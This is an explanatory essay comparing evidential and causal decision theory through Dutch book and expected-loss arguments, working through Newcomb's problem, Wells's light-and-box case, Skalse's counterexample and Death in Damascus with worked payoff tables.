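# Sure-Loss and Expected-Loss Arguments as Tests of Rival Decision Theories

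## The two theories and the two kinds of argument

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when he is unsure of the outcome. Its standard answer is that he should average the values of each act's possible outcomes, giving more weight to the likelier ones, and choose the act with the highest average. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both accept this answer but differ over how to set the weights. Under EDT, the agent asks how likely each outcome is given that he performs the act. Under CDT, he asks what he can expect the act to bring about, without changing his opinion of anything outside his influence. For most everyday choices, the two methods lead to the same act. The exceptions arise when an act is a sign of something it does not cause, as in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle published by Robert Nozick in 1969 that involves a reliable predictor.

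Philosophers on each side have tried to settle the dispute with two kinds of argument about money. In a sure-loss argument, or Dutch book, followers of the rival theory make choices that together lose them money however the world turns out. In an expected-loss argument, they pay more for something than it is worth on average, although they could have declined it for free. However, calculating that average requires probabilities, and EDT and CDT disagree about which probabilities to use.

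### Two expected values

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1. If someone has credence 0.3 in rain, and a ticket pays $10 when it rains and nothing otherwise, the expected value of the ticket for him is 0.3 × $10 + 0.7 × $0, or $3. To extend this to acts, take a list of states S, exactly one of which is true, and let v(A, S) be the value of the outcome if the agent performs act A in state S. The two theories then use these formulas:

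Evidential expected value of A = Σ P(S | A) × v(A, S)

Causal expected value of A = Σ P(S) × v(A, S), where the states S are ones that the agent's act cannot influence

Σ means the sum over all states. P(S | A) is the credence in S conditional on A, which equals P(S and A) divided by P(A). In the causal formula, P(S) is the agent's pre-choice credence in S, meaning his credence before he takes account of which act he will perform. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Brian Skyrms (1980) and David Lewis (1981) gave CDT essentially this form. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had already distinguished the two quantities in 1978. On their account, the first measures how welcome the news of the act would be, and the second measures how well the act serves the agent's goals.

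The causal formula is restricted to states that the act cannot affect, and an example from Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows why. A student notices that, whether she passes her exam or fails it, she will have had more fun if she did not study, and concludes that she should not study. She mistakenly treats passing as if it had nothing to do with studying. EDT corrects this by letting the weights vary with the act. With a 0.9 chance of passing if she studies and 0.2 if she does not, and Schwarz's values for the outcomes, studying scores 0.1 and not studying −0.6. CDT corrects it by using states that studying cannot change. Suppose she has credence 0.2 that she would pass regardless, 0.7 that she would pass only if she studied, and 0.1 that she would fail regardless. The causal formula then gives the same scores, 0.1 and −0.6.

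Another of Schwarz's examples separates the theories. An agent is sure that smoking does not cause cancer. He believes instead that a gene disposes people both to smoke and to develop cancer, so that smoking is a sign of the gene. His credence in cancer is 0.8 conditional on smoking and 0.2 conditional on not smoking. He enjoys smoking a little and dreads cancer a great deal:

| | Cancer | No cancer |
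|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −9 | 1 |
| Do not smoke | −10 | 0 |

EDT gives smoking 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and not smoking 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, so according to EDT he should not smoke. CDT uses his credence in cancer before he chooses. If he thinks he is as likely to smoke as not, that credence is 0.5. Smoking then scores −4 and not smoking −5, so according to CDT he should smoke. Any other credence would give the same verdict, because smoking is better by one unit whether or not he gets cancer, and does not affect whether he gets it. Decision theorists call this *dominance*: smoking dominates not smoking.

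Defenders of EDT reply that a realistic smoker would already have noticed his craving. The craving gives him whatever evidence there is about the gene, so smoking adds none, the two conditional credences are equal, and EDT also recommends smoking. Whether or not that reply succeeds, the original example illustrates why the accusation that "followers of this theory do worse on average" can mislead. Smokers do fare worse on average, at −7 against −2 for non-smokers. A causal theorist accepts both figures but denies that they measure the effect of smoking, since the gene is more common among smokers.

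### Losing whatever happens

Dutch book arguments were originally about credences. Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in 1926 to support the view that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. The argument needs a link between belief and betting. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek says that someone with credence p in a proposition puts a value of p dollars on a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true, and is willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price.

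Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 in no rain. A bookmaker sells him a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and another that pays $1 if it doesn't, for 60 cents each, or $1.20 in total. Exactly one ticket will win, so he gets back $1 and loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If his credences had been 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from him instead, paying 80 cents for the pair and collecting $1.

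The agent's credences explain why he accepts each ticket, but arithmetic is enough to show that he loses, without any probability of rain. More generally, the Dutch book theorem shows that a bookmaker can construct such a set of bets against any prices that break the laws of probability. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that no such set exists against prices that obey those laws. Hájek insists that the argument is worthless without the converse. He remarks that everyone who breaks the laws of probability will eventually die, but that this is no reason to obey them, since those who obey them will die too.

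A Dutch book is supposed to expose a fault that the agent could have found by examining his own opinions, so the bookmaker must be able to choose her offers without private information. By convention, she knows the agent's prices but no more than he does about the weather. Suppose instead that she knows tomorrow's weather, and that the agent has faultless credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. If it is going to rain, she sells him the ticket on no rain for 40 cents. If it is going to stay dry, she sells him the ticket on rain for 60 cents. Unless he guesses what her offer reveals, he loses in both cases, and only because he knows less than she does. Hájek adds that her knowledge is harmless when the set of bets is fixed, because knowing the outcome lets her profit in the actual circumstances but cannot make those bets lose in every other possible circumstance.

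Cases with predictors strain this convention, because a seller who has forecast the buyer's choice seems to know something the buyer does not. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) anticipate this objection to their own scenarios and suggest that an outside predictor could prepare the goods and hand them to a seller who never looks inside.

### Losing over time

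In a diachronic Dutch book, the bets come at different times. The best-known one supports *conditionalisation*, the rule that someone who learns E, and nothing stronger, should set their new credence in any proposition A equal to their old credence in A conditional on E. *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) recounts that David Lewis proved the underlying theorem in a 1972 handout for a Princeton seminar, and that Paul Teller published it the next year with Lewis's permission.

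William Talbott (2008), in a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Bayesian epistemology, gives the strategy in small change. The agent is about to learn whether T is true. His credence in T is 0.2, and his credence in another proposition, S, is 0.5 conditional on T. Conditionalisation would therefore have him move to 0.5 in S on learning T. He plans to move to 0.6. Knowing this, the bookmaker makes two bets with him in advance:

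- She sells him, for 2 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if T is true.
- She buys from him, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if S is true. If T turns out false, this bet lapses and she gets her money back.

If T turns out true, she then sells him a ticket that pays $1 if S is true, for 60 cents. Each price is fair by the credences he has at the time. His gains and losses, in cents, are these:

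| | 10-cent ticket on T | Conditional ticket on S | Later ticket on S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T false | −2 | 0 | no sale | −2 |
| T true, S true | +8 | −50 | +40 | −2 |
| T true, S false | +8 | +50 | −60 | −2 |

The scheme works mainly because, if T is true, he sells a bet on S for 50 cents and buys it back for 60. These trades alone would lose him 10 cents if T is true and nothing if T is false. The small bet on T spreads that loss over both cases. In general, the sure loss is the gap between the planned credence and the conditional one, multiplied by the initial credence in the evidence. Here that is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 cents on a one-dollar stake.

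The bookmaker knew the agent's plan, but nothing about S or T that he did not know. The argument depends on his having a plan. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out that someone who arrives at a new credence after learning the evidence, without following a rule fixed beforehand, is not vulnerable to the strategy. The theorem also requires that the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another, as Gallow shows in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*. If they overlap, a person who conditionalises may be certain that his credence in their conjunction will rise whichever piece he learns. A bookmaker can then buy bets on the conjunction from him now and sell them back later at a higher price.

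### The same rule without a sure loss

Brown (1976), in *Conditionalization and Expected Utility*, defended conditionalisation with an argument that involves no bookmaker. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out the steps. An agent will learn one of several mutually exclusive propositions and then choose an act. If he conditionalises, then whichever proposition E he learns, he will choose an act with the highest expected value by his present credences conditional on E. Any other updating rule leads him, given E, to an act whose expected value by those credences is the same or lower. Multiplying both expected values by his present credence in E leaves their order unchanged, and adding up the results for every E gives the expected value of each plan. By his present credences, therefore, planning to conditionalise has at least as high an expected value as planning to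 update in any other way. Its expected value is strictly higher if the rival plan ever replaces an act that was uniquely best.

Talbott's agent also illustrates this. Suppose that, if T is true, he will have the chance to buy a $1 ticket on S for 55 cents. His credence in S will then be 0.6, so he will buy it. By his initial credences, the ticket is worth 50 cents if T is true, so buying it would have an expected cost of 5 cents. Since T has probability 0.2, his plan has an expected cost of one cent. If he conditionalised instead, he would decline the ticket and pay nothing. But he would gain 45 cents if S and T were both true, so the argument against his plan depends entirely on using his initial credences to weigh that gain against the possible loss.

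Defenders of conditionalisation can take these credences for granted, because they are the agent's own and nobody in that debate disputes how to use them. Brown's averages weight each possible world by the agent's unconditional credence in it. This causes no problem when choosing to buy a ticket is no evidence about whether the ticket will win, and EDT and CDT agree in such cases. When the act is evidence about the state, anyone making an argument of the same form would first have to choose between P(S) and P(S | A).

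### What a lost bet proves

Neither Hájek nor Susan Vineberg, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, thinks that a sure loss alone shows an agent to be irrational. The agent may never meet a bookmaker, or he may anticipate one and refuse to bet. Vineberg adds that the same credences that expose him to a sure loss would give him a sure gain if he and the bookmaker swapped sides on every bet.

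The usual answer, which goes back to Ramsey, is that the money only makes vivid a fault that was already there. The agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 values the same pair of tickets at $1 when he considers them together, since they are certain to pay $1, and at $1.20 when he considers them one by one. Skyrms accordingly says in *Coherence* that worries about whether cunning bettors exist concern the "dramatic device" and not the logic. This is a good answer for simple cases like the rain tickets, but it depends on what Hájek calls the package principle, that the value of several bets together is the sum of their values taken singly. The principle can fail. Someone who needs bus fare home may care little about either of two prizes that are each too small to cover it, but a great deal about getting both. Hájek also observes that a credence and a betting price can differ when the agent sees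 a correlation between the proposition and the placing of the bet. This exception hardly matters for bets on the weather, but the problems that divide EDT from CDT are difficult precisely because what one does is correlated with what is true.

A sure loss is also not always the worst option. Hájek notes that losing a penny for certain is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. When someone knowingly pays a small sum, a critic has to consider what that person was paying to avoid.

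Diachronic books raise a further doubt, since it is unclear why a person's valuations on Monday and Tuesday should fit together as closely as his valuations at a single moment. David Christensen compares valuations at different times with the opinions of a husband and wife. A bookmaker could profit by betting with each spouse, but that would not make either of them irrational. Christensen also imagines a man who has taken a drug that will make him believe, an hour from now, that he can fly. If the man sells a bookmaker a $1 ticket on his being able to fly for a cent now, and buys it back for 99 cents once the drug has worked, he loses 98 cents whether he can fly or not. Yet nothing is wrong with his present credences, and it would be mad of him to adjust them to match his future opinion.

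Patrick Maher, building on Isaac Levi, argued that the bookmaker's strategy against agents who do not conditionalise fails if they foresee the later bet and so decline the earlier one. Skyrms answered that a bookmaker can arrange the offers so that the agent loses anyway. Maher then relied on a distinction between accepting a sure loss and choosing a dominated act, and held that only choosing a dominated act is irrational. The distinction matters for any sequence of choices in which the agent can at no single time avoid the whole loss.

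Despite these reservations, Oesterheld and Conitzer find Dutch books "arguably" more convincing than expected losses in the debate between EDT and CDT, because "the very meaning of ‘expectations’ is the subject of the debate". Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes a related complaint that authors often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. A loss in every row of a table seems to avoid both problems, since no choice of weights can turn it into a gain, but the table applies to the agent only if he accepts the bets. Whether he accepts them depends on how he calculates their value, and sometimes on what he expects himself to do later. The dispute about probabilities may therefore return in the steps that lead him to the sure loss.

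## Average winnings in Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. He may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected him to one-box, or left it empty if she expected him to two-box. The agent knows all this and knows that she is usually right, but nothing he does now can change what is in the opaque box.

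| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right with probability r, whichever choice the agent makes. The evidential expected values are then:

One box: r × $1,000,000

Both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000,000

If the predictor's accuracy, r, is 0.9, one-boxing wins an average of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. The averages are equal when r is 0.5005, and EDT recommends one-boxing for any higher r, so the predictor need only be slightly better than a coin toss. Nozick thought that people would disagree only about a nearly infallible predictor, and that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks Nozick was wrong about this. At 0.6, EDT still recommends one-boxing, which averages $600,000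 to two-boxing's $401,000.

Let p be the agent's credence, before choosing, that the million is in the opaque box. In CDT, one-boxing has a causal expected value of p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing, so its causal expected value is $1,000 higher whatever the value of p.

### The argument from average returns

If many people play against a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the one-boxers will go home with about $900,000 each on average and the two-boxers with about $101,000. One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Arif Ahmed and Huw Price turned the taunt into an argument in 2012, which Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out in steps like these:

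1. In Newcomb's problem, the average return to one-boxing is higher than the average return to two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. Therefore, one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. Therefore, CDT commits anyone facing the problem to the option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box.

Causal theorists accept the first two steps but dispute the third, in which "does better" could mean either that the people who one-box end up richer or that a given person would end up richer by one-boxing. The smoking example has the same ambiguity.

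In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), Wells identifies the disputed assumption by restating the argument in terms of expected returns. The first premise is that one-boxing has the highest expected return, and the second is that an option is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return. The conclusion is that one-boxing is the only rational option. In the first premise, "expected return" means evidential expected value. With that meaning, the second premise states EDT, which a causalist has no reason to grant.

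He suggests that the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. Followers of EDT get richer in Newcomb's problem than followers of CDT. If the best explanation of this is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT does not, that is evidence for EDT. This version does not assume EDT, but its explanation has to compete with others.

### Who had the chance of a million?

Causal theorists attribute one-boxers' higher average winnings to what was already in the boxes. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replies on behalf of two-boxers that "we never were given any choice about whether to have a million". The opaque box was already empty when they chose. Gibbard and Harper had concluded in 1978 that if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will be richly rewarded. Lewis changes "rewarded" to "pre-rewarded" because the irrational act does not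 cause the reward. James Joyce (1999) held that the two-boxer makes the best of the situation he is in, while the one-boxer leaves $1,000 behind.

Wells supports this reply with a problem he calls Bluecomb. The boxes and sums are the same, but the person who fills the opaque box looks at the agent's eyes instead of predicting his choice, and puts the million there if she judges them to be blue. Suppose that a blue-eyed player always takes one box and a green-eyed player always takes both. The blue-eyed player gets far richer, but nobody would infer that he chooses well, since he gives up $1,000 every time. Wells argues that if Newcomb's predictor relies on a brain scan, one-boxers get rich for the same kind of reason. They tend to have the neural property that she looks for, and she gives people with that property a chance of the million. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a fictional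 two-boxer draw the related conclusion that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create in the long run, not the wealth they have.

Neal describes a predictor who could work in much this way with present-day methods. She sorts people into categories by ordinary facts, such as whether they have studied philosophy, and finds out from trials how often the members of each category take one box. In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If she predicts one-boxing for a random 13.9% of the first category and for everyone in the second, she is right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. His figures imply these average winnings, to the nearest thousand dollars:

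| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| First category | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Second category | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

Among people who get the million, two-boxers win $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the same is true among people who do not get it. Overall, however, two-boxers average far less, because most one-boxers get the million and most two-boxers do not.

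The example also shows that EDT and CDT conflict only if the agent is ignorant enough for his choice to be evidence of what the predictor predicted. If he knows his category and her policy, he learns nothing about the opaque box from his choice, so EDT too recommends taking both boxes. Ahmed had described Newcomb's problem as science fiction that no real person will ever face, and Neal's main contribution is to show that people could be this ignorant. Neal calculates that the theories can still conflict even though each person knows a great deal about himself that the predictor does not. In one scenario with a predictor who is right 70% of the time, a person who knows that he has a trait shared by only 20% of people should still think her about 56% likely to be right about him. That is above 50.05%, so EDT still recommends one-boxing.

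The closest thing to a trial is an experiment that Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from their answers to earlier questions, though no such program existed, and 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have predicted about 70% of the choices correctly. Neal thinks this figure is probably too high, because they picked the rule using the same 40 people.

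Neal holds that it is rational to take both boxes in all such realistic cases, but he treats a nearly perfect predictor differently. He thinks she could be that accurate only by simulating each participant's thoughts in detail. If the simulation is conscious, someone deliberating cannot tell whether he is the real participant or the simulated one, and his choice may be what causes her to put the million in the box. In that case, Neal argues, CDT also recommends one-boxing. If he is right, a causalist need not defend two-boxing in the version of the problem where it is most costly.

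Not everyone accepts the comparison with eye colour. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, defend a third theory, on which an agent asks what output of his decision procedure would be best, given that a good predictor's forecast depends on the same procedure. They agree that a problem is unfair if it rewards people directly for how they decide. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to what she expects people to do, and anyone can get the million by being predictably disposed to take one box. The observer in Bluecomb is different, since nobody chooses the colour of his eyes. A causalist will reply that by the time the agent is choosing, he can no longer affect the prediction. The two sides disagree about whether a past prediction can count as depending on a present choice, and comparing average winnings cannot settle that.

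Lewis came to a similar view of the dispute between CDT and EDT, which he regretfully called a standoff. He wondered whether one-boxers should at least agree that a predictor could enrich the irrational, whatever rationality turns out to be. To test this, he imagined that she leaves the million only when she predicts the choice that EDT counts as irrational. Suppose that this choice is two-boxing. Two-boxing is then a sign of the million, so EDT recommends it, contrary to the supposition. The same contradiction follows if the choice is one-boxing. If EDT counts neither choice as irrational, she never leaves the million, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 and one-boxing is irrational after all. Every case ends in contradiction, so no such problem is possible. An evidentialist who is sure that one option comes with a fortune will therefore think it rational, so he can consistently reject the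 two-boxers' excuse that the predictor enriches the irrational.

### A case with equal opportunities

Wells tries to break the standoff with a problem in which no choice is evidence of a fortune and everyone has the same chances. He begins with a fair coin toss that determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent must either buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free. If that is the whole problem, both theories recommend taking it for free, since buying it leaves the agent $3,000 worse off whatever it contains.

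He then adds a predictor and a light. After someone has filled the box, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy it. She turns the light on if the box holds the cheque and she expects him to take the box for free, and off if the box holds the invoice and she expects him to buy it. In the other two cases, she tosses a coin to decide. The agent may look at the light at no cost before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

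Consider Eva, who follows EDT and expects to go on following it. For simplicity, assume that she takes the predictor to be infallible. If she sees that the light is on, she reasons that buying would mean that the predictor expected her to buy. The light would then be on only if the box held the cheque. If she takes the box for free, the cheque has probability 2/3. With the light off, buying leaves a 1/3 chance of the cheque, and taking the box for free would mean that it certainly holds the invoice. Her evidential expected values are:

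| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | about $2,667 |
| Light off | about −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Without looking | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

So she will buy the box if she looks, whatever she sees. Before looking, she would much rather not buy it. She can foresee this, so she compares the two options. If she looks, her expected loss is $2,000. If she does not, she expects $1,000 minus the fee, which is a loss of $1,000. She therefore pays the fee and takes the box for free. Wells and Eva both also work through the case with a predictor who is 99% reliable.

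Casey follows CDT. However likely the cheque is, taking the box for free is better by $3,000, so she will take it whether the light is on or off, and she has no reason to pay the fee. If both women play every month, Casey gains $1,000 a month on average and Eva loses $1,000.

These averages do not depend on assuming CDT. Before anyone looks at the light, Eva and Casey agree that the cheque has probability 1/2 and that neither option changes this. Eva ends up $2,000 behind Casey whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the difference in their wealth does not depend on that probability. Wells concludes that in this problem, unlike in Newcomb's, better choices are the best explanation of who gets richer.

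It was already known that EDT can favour paying to avoid information. Wells mentions a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box for free. Eva would take both boxes whatever she saw, so with a 90% reliable predictor she would pay up to $799,000 to choose without looking. If the fee were any lower than that, she would still end up richer on average than Casey, which is why Wells needed a case with a coin.

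An evidentialist might object that Eva pays only because she cannot commit herself in advance. If she could instruct a proxy to look at the light and then take the box for free, EDT would recommend doing so, and she would do as well as Casey. Wells answers that Casey cannot commit herself in advance either, so this inability does not explain why only Eva loses.

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells's main claim is true in any decision problem Wells has described. He derives four possible problems from the example and argues that in each, followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT, although EDT's followers typically also have better opportunities. He also offers his own case, in which the opportunities are equal and followers of CDT end up worse off. According to Weatherson, Ahmed's central complaint is that Eva and Casey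 are not in equivalent situations at the first stage. Eva knows that she will use EDT at the second stage and Casey knows that she will use CDT, so they have different evidence about what will happen if they look.

That is true, but the same reply applies to the argument from average winnings in Newcomb's problem. Weatherson points out that a one-boxer who knows his own theory expects the box to be full, while a two-boxer expects it to be empty. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the original argument against CDT is unfair too. Wells's case therefore at least shows that evidentialists can't consistently rely on average returns in Newcomb's problem while dismissing them in his case.

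### Every theory has a richer rival

Even a fair comparison in a single problem may mean little, because someone can design a problem to favour almost any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with the rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. The rule is absurd, but its followers would do well if a reliable predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else.

That example is easy to dismiss, as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves do, because the predictor pays people for their method and not for what they do. In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) constructs a problem without this defect. The problem can be built for any theory, X, that always permits at least one option. An agent may take either a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. Before setting up the boxes, someone worked out what X permits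 in this very problem. She left the opaque box empty if X permits taking it, and put $2,000 in it if X does not.

If X permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, while someone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If X permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing, while someone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. If X permits both, the opaque box is empty, and followers of a rival theory that requires taking the transparent box do at least as well as followers of X and sometimes better. So in every case, X has a rival whose followers win more. If X's defenders amend it to handle this problem, the same method produces a new problem for the amended theory.

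The opportunity reply fails here because the boxes contain the same sums whoever is choosing. The sums depend on what X permits, not on whether the agent follows X, so nobody has to predict his choice. One alternative is that followers of X and followers of its rival have different beliefs about what they will do, so they face different problems. Skalse thinks this may be a satisfactory answer but notes that it would also rule out comparisons in Newcomb's problem between agents who know which theory they follow. Another is that X is right to recommend the transparent box, since its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. But a follower of the rival theory seems right to take the opaque box, and it is odd if what is rational depends on which theory the agent already holds.

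Weatherson's own example shows how arbitrary the result of such a contest can be. A chooser sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who has not seen the coin then guesses how it landed. The demon has already predicted, very reliably, what the chooser will announce on heads and on tails. If the announcement is no help, or is a surprise, the demon guesses at random. The chooser's payoffs are:

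| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

On heads, everyone should announce "Up". On tails, EDT recommends "Down", which yields 44 because the demon will probably have predicted it and will guess correctly. "Up" would leave the demon guessing at random, for an average of 34. Followers of EDT get 40 on heads and 44 on tails, or 42 on average. A version of CDT that Gallow defends recommends "Up" on tails. "Up" yields 34 on average if the demon predicted it and 40 if not, while "Down" yields 22 if the demon predicted "Up" and 44 if not. This theory favours the option with the larger total. Its followers always announce "Up", so the demon learns nothing from the announcement, and they average 127.

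Most of that advantage comes from the payoff of 400, which is available only on heads, where the theories agree. If that payoff were below 60, EDT's followers would win more on average, though neither theory's advice would change. Weatherson concludes that average winnings measure which theory would have been best to adopt at the outset. EDT and Gallow's theory both evaluate an act by its prospects at the time of choice, and a follower of either may do badly because of what others foresee about him.

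### Why the two-boxer does not lose money

Followers of one decision theory can win less than followers of a rival without losing any money. In Newcomb's problem the boxes are free, and a two-boxer leaves with at least $1,000. The predictor also could not easily profit by charging for entry because, as Oesterheld and Conitzer observe, a causal decision theorist may realise that the opaque box will be empty, and so would not pay more than $1,000 to play.

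This limit applies if he is certain that she will be right. If he thinks her 99% reliable, he expects to win $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $11,000, and will pay up to that amount. At that price he will usually lose $10,000, but his rare wins are large enough that he breaks even on average. An evidentialist who expected to take both boxes would put the same value on the game. Oesterheld and Conitzer had to design a different problem, the Adversarial Offer, to make a follower of CDT pay more than he gets back on average when he could have declined for free.

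## Which probabilities the chooser may use in Death in Damascus

A seller who wants to charge a causal decision theorist more for something than it returns on average has to know how much the theorist thinks it is worth, which depends on the theorist's credences at the time. In Newcomb's problem, the theorist's credence that the opaque box contains the million makes no difference to his choice, because two-boxing dominates one-boxing. In Death in Damascus, which also appears in Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper, the choice depends entirely on such a credence.

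They begin with an old story, which Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces back at least to the ninth century. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there, having known all along that their appointment was in Aleppo. Now suppose that the man knows how Death works. Death has an appointment book, which he fills in weeks ahead using highly reliable predictions, and a person dies if and only if the book names the city he is in. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the man's options are:

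| | Book says Damascus | Book says Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1 |
| Go to Aleppo | 1 | 0 |

Neither option dominates the other. The man cannot change the book, so CDT uses his credence before choosing about which city it lists. For simplicity, assume he thinks Death's predictions are infallible. His credence that the book lists Damascus must then equal his credence that he will stay there. If this is 0.8, going to Aleppo has a causal expected value of 0.8 and staying has 0.2, so he should go. But once he leans towards going, he has new evidence about the book. If his credence that he will stay falls to 0.2, staying has a value of 0.8 and going has 0.2, so he should stay.

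EDT's advice is more stable because, conditional on either choice, Death will be waiting. Both options therefore have an evidential expected value of 0, and EDT is indifferent between them.

### Three views of the man's credences

A causal theorist could apply the formula to the credences the man has when he first considers the problem. If his credence that he will stay in Damascus is 0.8, he should go to Aleppo, even though deciding to go will convince him that he has made a mistake.

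Andy Egan argued in 2007 that CDT is wrong about cases like this. In one of his examples, Mary is considering whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10 and not shooting is worth 0. She is a good shot and doubts that she will shoot. But most people who attempt murder do so because of a brain lesion that also ruins their aim. Suppose her credence that a shot would hit is 0.8. Shooting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, so under CDT she should shoot. If deciding to shoot lowers that credence to 0.3, the expected value falls to −4. Egan thinks it is plainly irrational to do something that one confidently expects to cause the worse outcome.

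Armendt replies that Egan applies CDT's earlier advice to a later decision. Shooting was the right recommendation given Mary's initial credences, but once she comes to expect a miss, CDT recommends that she refrain. He argues that CDT needs no amendment, because a rational agent should base a choice on all of their relevant beliefs when making it.

Brian Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce describe how those beliefs should develop. On their view, often called deliberational CDT, a rational agent does not act on his first calculation if he can still get relevant information for free by noticing which way he is leaning. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, breaks the process into four steps:

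1. Calculate the causal expected value of every option from current credences.
2. Become more confident of choosing the option that scores highest.
3. Adjust the credences about the world to fit.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

The man who starts with a credence of 0.8 that he will stay might lower it to 0.6 after one round. Aleppo still looks better, by 0.6 to 0.4, so he lowers it again. If he overshoots to 0.3, staying looks better and he raises his credence. It is stable only at 0.5, where both options score 0.5. Armendt notes that an agent who adjusts his credences in jumps may swing back and forth for a while, but will settle if the jumps shrink suitably over time.

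If the journey to Aleppo lowers his utility by 0.1 whether or not he survives, the resting point moves from 0.5 to 0.55, the credence in staying at which CDT rates staying and going equally. EDT now recommends staying, since it assigns 0 to staying and −0.1 to going. In Newcomb's problem, the same process ends with the agent certain that he will take both boxes, because CDT rates that option higher whatever his credences are.

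At the equilibrium of 0.5, the man must still choose a city, and deliberational theorists disagree about how he may do so. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, describes two of their answers. William Harper held that only a random choice with the equilibrium probabilities is permissible, so that the agent "will have reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". Joyce allows him to pick either city by any arbitrary means, because neither looks better than the other. Skyrms sometimes treats the equilibrium as only a pair of credences, as Schwarz points out, and Arntzenius takes the same approach. On that reading, the man is equally confident of each choice, but the theory provides no way to choose.

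Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn reject the starting point of this process, because they deny that an agent can have usable credences about acts he is still deciding whether to perform. Levi's slogan was that "deliberation crowds out prediction". One argument for this view concerns bets. If someone offers the man a ticket that pays $1 if he stays in Damascus, he can make it win by staying. The price he would pay for it therefore depends on what he wants to do, and seems a poor measure of how likely he thinks he is to stay.

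Under this restriction, CDT lacks a probability it needs, the man's credence about which city is written in the book. That credence is an average of two conditional credences, one for each choice, weighted by his credences that he will make those choices, so he can't calculate it without the weights. He can't get it from other evidence either, such as Death's look of surprise. If he thinks Death infallible, any credence about the book commits him to the same credence about his own act. EDT needs only the conditional credences, but Levi and Spohn must take those as basic, because the usual definition of P(S | A) divides by P(A), his credence that he will perform the act.

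In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek answered Levi by arguing that deliberation needs credences about one's own acts, and Lu finds his case the most persuasive in the debate. The argument from bets is weaker than it looks, since a distorted betting price does not prove that the bettor has no credence. Joyce also defended such credences, and a deliberator seems able to expect that he will stay while remaining free to decide otherwise. Yang Liu and Huw Price suggested in 2018 that Levi and Joyce disagree mostly about terms.

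Lu adds that the instability remains even if Levi is right, because the man can still *suppose* that he will stay and see that he would then do better to go.

### Ratifiable acts

Decision theorists call an act ratifiable if it still has the highest causal expected value once the agent supposes that he will choose it. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) gives essentially this definition. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable, because it has the higher causal expected value whichever choice the agent supposes he will make.

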